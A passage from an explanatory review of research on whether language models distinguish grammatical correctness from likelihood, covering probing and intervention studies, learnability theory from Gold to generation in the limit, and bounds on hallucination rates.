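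These languages differ a good deal in word order and word endings, so the probes can't have learned only facts about English. Probes trained on the other languages transferred poorly in the one model the researchers tried, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60. The researchers suggest this is because English dominates the model's training text. But these probes were trained on the other languages' benchmarks instead of on damaged sentences, which could also explain some of the difference.

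### Is the probe reading probability?

Damaging a sentence makes it both ungrammatical and less probable. A probe that detected only improbable text could therefore do well on damaged sentences, and would still have some success on the benchmarks.

The best evidence that the probes detect something other than probability comes from pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Both sentences are grammatical. Probability usually favours the plausible one, so a probe that detected probability should favour it about as often. The probes favoured it substantially less often, although they had done better than probability on the grammar benchmarks.

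The probes' scores also had only a weak or moderate correlation with log probability, from 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and the benchmark. A low correlation does not by itself show that a probe tracks grammar, since random scores would have a correlation of zero. Nor should we expect zero from a good probe, because grammatical sentences are on average more probable. If half the sentences are grammatical, a perfect yes-or-no detector would have a correlation with probability of about:

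0.87 × (2 × AUC − 1)

Probability has an AUC of about 0.6 on BLiMP, so a perfect grammaticality detector's scores would have a correlation of about 0.17 with probability. The probes' correlations were a little higher, at 0.23 to 0.31, so their scores may partly reflect probability beyond what grammar explains.

The activations contain information about probability. The researchers trained another probe to predict a sentence's mean log probability from its last token's activations, and it accounted for 51% to 68% of the variation in log probability on the benchmarks. Adding the log probability as an input to the grammar probe did not consistently improve it, perhaps because the probe could already get whatever was useful from the activations.

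The same activations can hold separate information about grammaticality and probability, just as a position on a map records both how far north and how far east a place is. A grammar probe needs a direction that differs enough from the direction for probability, and the plausibility results suggest that it found one. The information about grammaticality was also spread widely. Probes restricted to about ten well-chosen activations from the whole model still worked well on BLiMP, and even randomly chosen activations gave some signal.

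### One direction for many kinds of error

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* used the simpler difference-of-means probe on 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained each probe on samples of 1,600 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and David Adger's textbook, then tested it on all 67 sets in BLiMP. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it did significantly better than probes trained with shuffled labels, with a margin of at least 5 percentage points.

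The smallest model's probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets (13%), while those of the largest, Qwen3-14B, succeeded on 63 (94%). Every model except the smallest had at least 27 successes. An accuracy of about 55% can be enough to count as a success, which is a fairly low bar. In the five models with the strongest results, the successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy.

For 40 of the sets, the researchers knew at which word each ungrammatical sentence goes wrong, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes trained and tested on the word before the error detected nothing, as expected, because the sentence is still correct at that point. Probes did detect a difference at the error and at the end of the sentence. They were more accurate at the error but succeeded on more sets at the end. The models' activations therefore seem to reflect an error when it appears and to retain some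 information about it afterward.

A probe trained on one kind of error usually also worked on others. When the researchers left out tests on the kind of error used in training, the success rate at the end of the sentence fell by only 2.2 percentage points on average. But accuracy was 6.6 points higher on average when the training and test errors were of the same kind. The direction therefore seems to reflect both ungrammaticality in general and the specific kind of error.

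### Training against probability

The researchers also trained probes on misleading examples, taking grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. Any probe that relied on probability should have failed after this training.

The probes' accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the 25 models, and it rose in some, by up to 6.1 points. Training that made probability a better clue than usual also caused drops, of up to 2.6 points, so small losses are not a clear sign that the probes needed probability. For a probe with an accuracy of 65%, though, losing 3.2 points would remove about a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

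This is good evidence that the direction does not just represent probability, but it is less informative about likely errors. The researchers changed only the probes' training sentences and tested the probes on the usual ones. The "probable" ungrammatical sentences were also only the most probable ones in benchmarks built mostly from templates. Such a sentence might be probable because its words are common, while "The key to the cabinets are missing" is probable because people tend to make that error.

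### Overlap with plausibility and truth

Sentences can seem bad for many reasons besides grammar, so a probe trained on grammar might detect badness in general. The researchers tested this with 26 sets of grammatical sentences that differed in some other way, such as how plausible, true, emotionally arousing or easy to picture they were. Probes trained on grammar succeeded on 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% when they were trained on one kind of grammatical error and tested on another. Probes trained on the other properties succeeded on 11.5% of grammar tests. Grammar and the other properties overlap somewhat, but only in a few of the sets.

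They also trained probes on sensible sentences and tested them on nonsensical ones, where both the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences described impossible events. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on average. A probe that detected general badness should have done much worse, because all the nonsensical sentences are bad in some way.

Finally, they subtracted the overlap. If φ is the direction for plausibility or another property, the part of θ that lies along φ can be removed like this:

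θ′ = θ − [(θ · φ) / (φ · φ)] × φ

In the two-activation example, θ was (4, 2). If φ is (0, 1), the formula subtracts (0, 2) and leaves (4, 0). The new probe ignores the second activation, so the sentence at (1, −1) gets a total of 4 instead of 2.

Removing the average of all 26 directions, or only the most similar one, barely changed how well the probes detected grammaticality. Removing the average direction of probes for other grammatical errors did stop them from detecting it, which shows that the method can remove a signal when one is present. However, the method removes only one direction at a time, so a probe could still share something with plausibility that the removed direction does not capture.

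### Why the two studies disagree about probability

The probes trained on damaged sentences did better than probability on all three English benchmarks, while the difference-of-means probes often did worse. Some of this difference arises because the difference-of-means probes first had to classify each sentence on its own, which is harder than choosing the grammatical sentence in a pair. When the difference-of-means probe and probability both chose within pairs, the probe was between 13.4 percentage points worse and 6.9 points better, depending on the model. Model size may also matter, since this probe tended to do better in larger models and the study that trained probes on damaged sentences used no model with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

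The layer probably matters too. The damaged-sentence probes did best in the middle layers, such as layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference-of-means probes always used the last layer, which feeds directly into the prediction of the next token. At the end of a sentence, that token usually belongs to a new sentence, so predicting it may not require much information about the grammar of the old one.

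The damaged-sentence probes were also trained on tens of thousands of sentences instead of 1,600, and could learn which activations to ignore. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* divided log probability by the number of tokens, even when comparing sentences within a pair. If "likes" is one token and a rarer verb form is two, dividing can change which sentence scores higher, so the paper may have understated how well probability picks out the grammatical sentence.

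The simpler probe was designed to test how much a single, easily understood direction could reveal, not to achieve the highest possible accuracy. Its lower scores therefore do not conflict with the finding that a better-trained probe can extract more.

### Do the probes work on likely errors?

Neither study reports how well its probes did on the two kinds of sentence that separate correctness from likelihood, which Katzir illustrated with the cabinets and the lettuce. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* opens with the pair about the cabinets and the rusted key, but its scores are for whole benchmarks or broad categories. The benchmarks in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* include nonsensical sentences with one or two centre-embedded clauses, much like the lettuce sentence, but the accuracy figures are averages over these and many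 other constructions.

The published scores do allow a partial answer. Suppose that probability favours the correct sentence in a share a of the pairs, and that the probe does so in a larger share b. Even if the probe is right wherever probability is right, that accounts for only a. The rest of its successes must come from pairs where probability is wrong, so its accuracy on those pairs is at least:

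(b − a) / (1 − a)

The table applies this to the subject-verb agreement pairs in BLiMP.

| Model | Probability correct | Probe correct | Probe's minimum accuracy where probability is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 97% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 95% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 94% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 79% | 91% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88% | 88% | 0% |

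In five of the six models, the probe must therefore have scored the correct sentence higher in most of the pairs where the wrong sentence was more probable. The true figures are probably higher, because the minimum assumes that the probe was right in every pair where the correct sentence was more probable. For OLMo 3 7B, the scores don't show whether the probe was right in most of the pairs where probability was wrong.

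This is the best evidence in either study for the second condition. However, probability may have been wrong on some pairs only because it was divided by the number of tokens, and a pair that a model gets wrong need not contain an error that people often make.

The same calculation gives a much weaker result for unrelated sentences. Across all of BLiMP, Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.58 for probability and 0.79 for the probe. The probe could therefore be right in as few as 50% of the cases where probability is wrong, which is no better than guessing. A direct test would need only a list of errors that people often make, a list of correct sentences that they rarely write, and the existing probes.

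### Information that a model does not use

Even a probe that passed such a test would meet only the first two conditions, because some of the information in a model's activations has no effect on what the model predicts.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do better on grammar tests when their activations reveal more about sentence structure. They trained probes on 32 models to recover which word depends on which, such as the link between a subject and its verb. Models with better probe scores did not do significantly better on BLiMP overall. On some of the harder sets, they also checked whether the probe found the link that mattered for each pair and whether the model chose the right sentence. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time. These probes looked for structure, not correctness, but the result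 is a reason not to assume that a model relies on whatever a probe can find.

The same is true of attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. GPT-2 has four heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend only to the wrong noun, such as "window" in "The woman by the window is". If GPT-2 depended on these heads to find the subject, it should have begun to give a higher probability to words that suit windows, like "dusty", than to words that suit women, like "amused".

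Timkey and Linzen scored GPT-2's predictions from 0, if it treated the window as the subject, to 1, if it treated the woman as the subject. Redirecting the four heads lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the woman as the subject. The effect was not significantly larger than that of redirecting four random heads, but the difference was significant on a second measure, based on all possible next words. They suggest that GPT-2 may also store information about the subject elsewhere. They tested only 48 sentences and the smallest version of GPT-2.

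### Changing what a model treats as plural

The most successful interventions involve grammatical number. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for the activations that most affect a model's choice between singular verbs ("is", "was") and plural verbs ("are", "were"). In each of six models, from GPT-2 to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a single direction in a late layer accounted for most of the effect.

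Schiffman measured agreement by the chance that a model favours plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one. This chance was at least 0.91 with only this direction kept, at most 0.25 with it removed, and at most 0.10 with it reversed. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. GPT-2 wrote "all men is created equal" when Schiffman reversed the direction during generation. The reversal also changed verbs other than the four used to find the direction.

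The model clearly uses information about whether the subject is singular or plural, which it needs, as Rita does, to follow the agreement rule. That isn't the same as marking a finished sentence as right or wrong. Reversing the direction makes "are" more probable after a singular subject, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model then registers an error.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) broke the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, into thousands of features, each active for only some words. When they removed certain "plural" features from a noun like "men", the model switched to singular verbs. Changing "singular" features had less effect. The model seems to mark plural nouns and treat everything else as singular by default. Larger Gemma and Llama models gave similar results.

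Some features that marked plural nouns had no effect on the verb. A probe could use them to identify plurals, although the model does not use them for agreement. Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers switched it on, but the model did not normally use it for the long-distance agreement they were studying. In ordinary sentences, it followed the number of a different noun. Interventions can therefore mislead as well, so to show that a model uses a feature, researchers also have to check that the feature is active in the right sentences without intervention.

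### Is there a general direction for correctness?

A model could have separate mechanisms for each rule, or a shared signal that something is wrong. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tested three constructions in four models and up to fifteen languages: number agreement, the choice of "he" or "she" to match a name, and sentences like "I know what she saw", where "what" fills the gap after "saw".

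They transferred one piece of information from one sentence to another. If b is the activations for "The man" and s those for "The men", the changed activations are:

b + (s · a − b · a) × a

Here a is a direction of length 1, trained so that the change has the desired effect on the next word. The change moves the activation for "The man" along a until its position matches that of "The men", and leaves the rest of the activation the same. If the model then favours "are", a encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

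Directions found in one language also worked in others, more strongly when the languages had similar grammar. But a direction for one construction had much less effect on the other two, whereas the probes' directions usually worked for many kinds of error. The two results are compatible because the construction directions switch between specific words. A direction that turns "is" into "are" need not turn "he" into "she", even in a model that also has a general signal for errors.

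Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues came closer to testing such a signal in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they found the 1% of individual activations, or units, that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points across seven models, compared with 1.7 points when they set random units to zero. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in a Gemma model to 0.8 in a DeepSeek one.

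So in at least some models, units that respond to errors also help produce the difference in probability. Different types of agreement shared many of these units, but no unit was in the top 1% for all 67 sets. The most general one, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. This looks more like several overlapping mechanisms than a single mechanism for correctness. The experiment cannot show that the units represent correctness separately from likelihood, because the researchers chose them using minimal pairs, in which the grammatical sentence is usually more probable.

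Neither of the two probing studies changed activations along the direction it had found. Researchers could test such a direction by shifting a model's activations towards "grammatical" after "The key to the cabinets" and checking whether "are" becomes less probable relative to "is". If the same shift also changed the model's preference for cold water over cold laptops, the direction would be a poor candidate for correctness.

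Researchers can also change graded preferences, which such a comparison would need. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, 2026) did this for verb bias, the tendency of a verb to appear in one grammatical structure more than another. Editing the direction for verb bias shifted which structure the model preferred. Zhou also found another case of information that the model contained but did not use when it produced text, in this case signals for prediction errors.

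### Why would a model track correctness at all?

Training rewards a model only for predicting text, so it favours a signal for correctness only if that signal helps with prediction. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* considers an explanation that other researchers have proposed for why models represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so keeping track of truth helps a model predict the text that follows. Grammatical errors may cluster in the same way, though nobody has checked this for the training text of the models in the study.

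Suppose that half of all documents are by careful writers, who make an error in 0.1% of their sentences, and half are by careless writers, who make an error in 10%. At the start of a document, the chance of an error in a sentence is about 5%. After one error, the writer is almost certainly careless, and the chance of an error in the next sentence rises to nearly 10%. A model that detects the first error can therefore predict the rest of the document better. It would be using correctness, as the third condition requires, but to estimate likelihood.

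A second explanation is that the models may have learned the difference between correct and incorrect sentences partly from explicit judgments about grammar in their training text. Linguistics papers list sentences labeled as ungrammatical, language courses correct typical mistakes, and the training text may also include the paper that introduced BLiMP. The 25 models in the study were all pretrained models, not chatbots, but pretraining text can still contain such material.

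That would not support the claim that the distinction is "entirely foreign" to language models, since a model can have the distinction no matter where it learned it. But it would weaken any argument that ordinary sentences alone can teach the distinction. The researchers suggest repeating the experiments on a model whose training text contains a controlled amount of discussion about grammar.

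## Can correctness be learned from correct examples alone?

In theory, a learner that sees only correct sentences can eventually produce only correct new sentences. It may still never work out which sentences are incorrect. Mathematicians have proved both results for idealised learners with unlimited time and memory, so the proofs establish what can be learned from correct examples, not what a particular language model has learned.

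Learning theorists call a correct sentence a positive example and a sentence labelled as incorrect a negative example. Training text contains very few negative examples. A sentence's absence from the text doesn't show that it is incorrect, because most correct sentences are absent too.

### Why a learner can't always find the rules

In 1967, Mark Gold described language learning as a game. A language is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of possible languages. An opponent picks a language from the list and shows its sentences one at a time, in any order, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. The learner succeeds if every guess is right from some point on, even if it never knows it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit.

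Gold proved that for some lists of possible languages, no learner can always succeed. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) show this with sequences of whole numbers, but the same argument works with nested clauses. Suppose a learner knows everything about English except how deeply clauses may nest. Its list contains L₀, which allows no nesting, L₁, which allows one level, L₂, which allows up to two, and so on. It also contains L∞, which has no limit.

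The opponent starts with sentences that have no nested clauses. The learner must eventually guess L₀, since these sentences might be the whole language. The opponent then adds sentences with one nested clause until the learner guesses L₁, then sentences with two, and so on forever. If the opponent eventually presents every sentence, the language is L∞, but the learner keeps returning to guesses that limit nesting. A learner that never guesses L₂ avoids this problem, but it fails whenever L₂ is the right answer.

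Guessing L∞ from the start doesn't help. If the true language is L₂, every example also belongs to L∞, so the learner can't discover from correct sentences alone that the guess is too broad. The learner could rule out L∞ from a single negative example, such as "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran" labelled as ungrammatical.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which lists a learner can handle. Every language on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its sentences that no smaller language on the list, lying entirely inside it, also contains. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess that language without the risk of guessing too broadly. For L₂, one sentence with two nested clauses is enough. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of sentences has a deepest one, and if that has seven nested clauses, L₇ contains the whole set. (If the learner is a computer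 program, it must also have a way to compute the tell-tales.)

Without L∞ on the list, the problem disappears, since the learner can always guess that the deepest nesting it has seen so far is the limit. Many cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with limits on the languages they consider. But the theorem assumes an opponent who can order the sentences to mislead the learner, which parents and writers don't do.

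### What a learner can conclude from silence

James Horning's 1969 thesis replaced the opponent with chance. The learner gets sentences at random from a grammar that gives each of its rules a probability. Horning showed that a learner can then identify such a grammar from correct sentences alone, by favouring simple grammars at the start and weighing each one by how well it predicts the sample. (The next section takes up the preference for simplicity.)

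Frequencies help because they turn absence into evidence. Suppose one grammar allows at most two nested clauses, and another allows three and would use them in one sentence in 1,000. If 10,000 sentences contain no example, the probability of that under the more generous grammar is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

A learner who never sees triple nesting can be fairly confident that the language excludes it if a grammar that allowed it would use it often. But if that grammar would use it in only one sentence in a million, the probability of seeing none in 10,000 sentences is 0.99, so its absence is almost no evidence that the language excludes it. This kind of indirect evidence therefore works badly for sentences that are correct but very rare, which are the ones that separate correctness from likelihood.

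Random examples are also not enough by themselves. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that detecting errors from correct examples alone is as hard as identifying the language, and they say this still holds when the examples are random. Horning's learner avoids this difficulty because each of its grammars predicts how often a construction should appear. Without those predictions, triple nesting could be allowed but too rare to have appeared yet, however many examples the learner had seen.

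### Producing correct sentences is easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but had the learner produce a sentence after each example instead of naming the language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces is correct and is one the opponent has not yet shown.

With the nested clauses, the learner can easily produce new correct sentences by nesting no more deeply than the deepest example so far. These sentences are correct in every language that still fits the examples, so the learner doesn't need to know which of those languages is the right one.

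Other lists offer no such safe choice, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list of infinite languages that is countable, meaning we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. The obvious method of trusting the first language on the list until an example contradicts it, then moving to the next, can get stuck as before. If a language that is too broad comes before the true one, no correct example will ever contradict it.

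At step n, their algorithm considers the first n languages and drops any that lack one of the examples. A remaining language is critical if it lies inside every remaining language before it. The algorithm then produces a new string from the last critical language.

In a small example with whole numbers instead of sentences, the true language is the multiples of 4, and the list contains the multiples of 3, 2, 4, 8 and 5, in that order.

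| Step | New example | Remaining languages (multiples of) | Critical languages (multiples of) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 3 (wrong) |
| 2 | 48 | 3, 2 | 3 | 3 (wrong) |
| 3 | 16 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 32 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 8 |

At step 4, the algorithm relies on the wrong language, the multiples of 8, but its output is still correct because every multiple of 8 is a multiple of 4.

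The general proof works the same way. Only finitely many languages come before the true one. Any of them that lacks a correct string is ruled out when the opponent shows that string, so the ones that remain all contain the true language. The true language is then critical and stays critical. Any critical language later in the list is contained in it, so the last critical language has only correct strings. The algorithm never identifies the true language among the critical ones, and by Gold's theorem it sometimes can't.

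### The price is breadth

The algorithm avoids errors by switching to narrower languages, and on some lists it never stops narrowing. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, point out that a program that wrote "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. So would a model that never nested a clause, although it might be unable to judge whether "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is grammatical. Writing without errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

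A learner can produce part of a language's full range of strings. As Mehrotra and colleagues explain, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei put a language's strings in a fixed order and asked what share of them the learner eventually produces, measured over longer and longer stretches of that order. For every countable list of candidate languages, one algorithm produces at least one eighth of the strings in the long run. Producing the full range is harder, and Karbasi and colleagues note that it can be as hard as identifying the language.

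### Spotting someone else's errors

Judging sentences is harder than producing them. Karbasi and colleagues considered a detector that sees correct examples and can check whether a text generator can produce any given string. The detector must settle on the right answer about whether the generator can produce an incorrect string. They proved that a detector can do this for a list of candidate languages exactly when a learner can identify the correct language on that list from correct examples.

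For example, a generator that nests clauses to any depth is correct only if the language is L∞. The opponent shows the detector sentences with no nesting until it flags the generator as making errors, then adds sentences with one more level of nesting until it does so again, and repeats this forever. The language is then L∞, so the generator is correct and the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

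Labelled examples remove this difficulty if every possible string eventually appears, marked as correct or incorrect. The detector can then answer "no errors" until it meets a string that is marked as incorrect and that the generator can produce. If the generator makes errors, such a string will eventually appear. This method works for every countable list.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is fairly loose, because raters see only a small sample of replies and reward other qualities besides correctness. The result matters more for interpreting the probing experiments. Any sentences in the training text that linguists had marked as ungrammatical would have given the models some of the negative examples that make detection possible.

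### When some of the examples are wrong

Real text contains many incorrect sentences, which Gold's opponent never shows. In 2025, Raman and Raman showed that generation remains possible for every countable list of languages if the number of errors is finite, essentially because the more recent half of the examples eventually contains no errors.

Mehrotra and colleagues allowed the errors to continue forever. Generation still works for every countable list if the errors' share of the examples shrinks towards zero, even if the examples also leave out infinitely many correct sentences. If the share stays above zero, generation becomes impossible for some lists.

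Suppose a text uses eleven constructions equally often, and there are eleven possible grammars, each of which forbids a different construction. Whichever grammar is right, about 9% of the text is ungrammatical. The learner can't tell which construction is the error, so any sentence it produces might be ungrammatical.

The share of errors in real text probably doesn't shrink to zero as a corpus grows, so the general guarantee doesn't cover real text. English could still be learnable, because the impossible lists depend on a text that fits several grammars equally well, and most English errors are much rarer than the correct form. Nested sentences with a missing verb could be an exception, if writers leave the verb out about as often as they include it.

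Errors in the examples more easily limit breadth, or how much of the language a learner covers. Mehrotra and colleagues found that errors that never stop appearing, however rare they become, can prevent a learner from covering any fixed share of a language. The learner can cover a fixed share if the examples arrive roughly in order from easy to hard and the proportion of errors shrinks to zero.

Errors also do more harm when the learner faces a stricter deadline. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, required the learner to succeed by a time that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. For some collections of languages, all of them uncountable, a single wrong string among the examples makes this impossible. If the learner can succeed despite one wrong string, it can also succeed despite any larger finite number of them.

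*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) lets a learner keep making errors forever, as long as they become vanishingly rare. Under this weaker requirement, a learner can handle some collections of languages that no learner can handle with only finitely many errors. The requirement is also closer to how people use language, since fluent speakers never stop making slips.

### From sorting strings to writing them

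None of these results involves a model's probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect a model's rate of invalid output to how well its probabilities sort valid strings from invalid ones. They consider a finite set of plausible strings, each either valid or an error, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then prove that:

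err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a string sampled from the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. The test counts a string as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid strings and errors.
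- δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the training distribution above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it.

If a model gets 10% of the test wrong, errors outnumber valid strings by 100 to 1, and δ is 0.02, then at least 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 17% of its output must be errors.

The proof deals separately with errors above the cut-off and valid strings below it. Each error above the cut-off adds 1/(2|E|) to the test's error rate, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Now suppose that valid strings below the cut-off make up 10% of the training distribution. If the model is well calibrated, about 10% of its output also falls below the cut-off. Valid strings there make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of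 at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 10% must be errors.

Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If the two shares differed, training could reduce the model's average surprisal by raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cut-off. A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything.

Kalai and colleagues give one example from grammar. A model that predicts each word from the two before it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Its prediction is based only on "out of" in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. By a version of the theorem for multiple-choice questions, it must be wrong at least half the time.

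### Why poor benchmark scores don't imply poor writing

This test sorts strings by a cut-off on probability, which works badly on grammar benchmarks. Language models still don't write many ungrammatical sentences, because the errors in the benchmarks are very different from the errors in text the models generate.

In the earlier numerical example, common messages have a probability of 10⁻⁶, rare ones have a probability of 10⁻¹², and each message has ten possible errors. Suppose 500,000 common messages make up half of all text, and 500 billion rare ones make up the other half. There are then about five trillion possible errors, and the cut-off is about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

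All the correct sentences are above the cut-off, and the faulty versions of rare messages, at 10⁻¹⁵, are below it. The cut-off misclassifies only the faulty versions of common messages, at 10⁻⁹, which are one in a million of the faulty strings. It therefore gets about one string in two million wrong on the Is-It-Valid test. On a benchmark with equal numbers of common and rare minimal pairs, the same probabilities have an AUC of 0.75.

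A low AUC on a benchmark therefore can't be substituted for err_iiv in the inequality. A good score on the Is-It-Valid test also doesn't show that a model can distinguish correctness from likelihood, because the test contains almost no likely errors. The inequality also gives only a minimum for the model's error rate. In this example the minimum is below zero, although a model that copied the writers exactly would make an error in 1% of its sentences.

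### Truth, morality and art

Katzir extends the distinction between correct and probable to science, moral judgement and art, and calls the implications for the role of language models in society "worrying". The theorems apply to any kind of correctness, as long as each string is either correct or incorrect. Karbasi and colleagues interpret each language on the list as a possible world, made up of the statements that are true in it. A collection of true statements may then not be enough to identify the false ones.

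The problem is worse for individual facts than for grammar. Someone who has learned the agreement rule can apply it to new sentences, but other people's birthdays don't help anyone work out Adam Kalai's. Each person also has 364 wrong birthdays and only one right one, so |V|/|E| is small and the inequality gives a meaningful lower bound on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no false statements. Popular misconceptions add to the problem, because a model that copies its text will repeat them.

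Science is less limited, because scientists don't learn only from true statements. An experiment can contradict a hypothesis, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step. These are negative examples, and a model that can use them is no longer restricted to correct examples, as Gold's learner was. Katzir's worry therefore applies more to a model that has only read about science than to one that can test its conclusions.

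The theorems apply to moral judgement only if we assume a fixed standard of right and wrong, and people disagree about what that standard is. Even if there is one, frequency is a poor guide to it, since common practice can be wrong. But people write that an act was cruel or unfair much more often than they write that a sentence was ungrammatical. A learner therefore gets many examples of conduct labelled as wrong, though the labels reflect the writers' own standards and often contradict each other.

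The theorems are least informative about art. A learner could treat the rules of the sonnet as a grammar, but a sonnet that follows them all may still be bad. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish degrees of error, and most judgements of art are about degree.

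## How could a model be built to keep correctness and likelihood apart?

A grammar whose rules have probabilities keeps correctness and likelihood apart automatically, but only if the text contains no errors. Larger models need another method, such as building sentences as trees, cutting off improbable words, training a separate judge of grammar, or modeling errors explicitly. Designers could also reward a model for being simple. This has produced tiny networks that follow a rule exactly for inputs of any length, but so far only with small artificial languages and error-free examples. Building in the separation may be unnecessary if ordinary training already captures the distinction and we only lack a way to read it out.

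### A grammar with five rules

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, used a miniature English whose only noun is "dogs". A simplified version needs five rules:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase | 1 |
| A noun phrase is "dogs" | 0.75 |
| A noun phrase is "dogs", another noun phrase, then "chase" | 0.25 |
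| A verb phrase is "sleep" | 0.5 |
| A verb phrase is "chase" followed by a noun phrase | 0.5 |

The rule with a noun phrase inside a noun phrase produces nested clauses. "Dogs dogs chase" means "dogs that dogs chase", and the inner "dogs" can have a clause of its own. To get the probability of a sentence, we multiply the probabilities of the rules that produce it:

P(dogs sleep) = 1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

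P(dogs dogs dogs dogs chase chase chase sleep) = 1 × 0.25³ × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

"Dogs dogs sleep" lacks a verb. No combination of the rules produces it, so its probability is zero.

A sentence is correct if it belongs to the grammar's support, the set of strings with a probability above zero. Its likelihood is how much probability the grammar gives it. If we cut the probability of nesting from 0.25 to 0.01 and raise that of plain "dogs" to 0.99, the sentence with three nested clauses becomes about 12,000 times less probable, but it is still correct. Long sentences can also be correct, because a product of positive probabilities is always above zero.

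*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) uses probabilistic grammars to answer critics who think a model of string probabilities cannot represent sentence structure. These grammars assign probabilities to strings and also represent their structure. Katzir's complaint that language models output only probabilities would apply equally to the five rules, even though they represent correctness perfectly.

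### What errors do to the grammar

Suppose writers sometimes leave out a nested verb. A single "dogs dogs sleep" in the corpus then makes the grammar's average surprisal infinite. We can fix this by adding a sixth rule that lets a noun phrase be "dogs" followed by another noun phrase. If the new rule has a probability of 0.01 and we lower that of correct nesting to 0.24, "dogs dogs sleep" has a probability of 0.00375. A correct sentence with four nested clauses has a probability of 0.0012. The support now includes the error, which is three times as probable as the correct sentence.

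We could still tell which sentences are correct, because we know that the sixth rule is there for errors. A sentence is correct if the other five rules can produce it. But a program that learned all six rules from text would have no way to distinguish the sixth from any other rule that writers seldom use.

### Building sentences as trees

Recurrent neural network grammars, which Chris Dyer and colleagues introduced in 2016, combine a neural network with the tree structure of a grammar. At each step, the network opens a phrase, writes a word or closes the current phrase. When it closes a phrase, it compresses the contents into a single list of numbers. After "The key to the cabinets", it can predict the verb from a summary of the whole phrase rather than from a sequence of words ending in "cabinets".

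Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues found in 2018 that networks built around syntax trees handled agreement better than LSTMs, while merely giving an LSTM information about the tree did not help. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* found that, for models trained on 1 million to 40 million words, the type of model mattered more than the amount of text.

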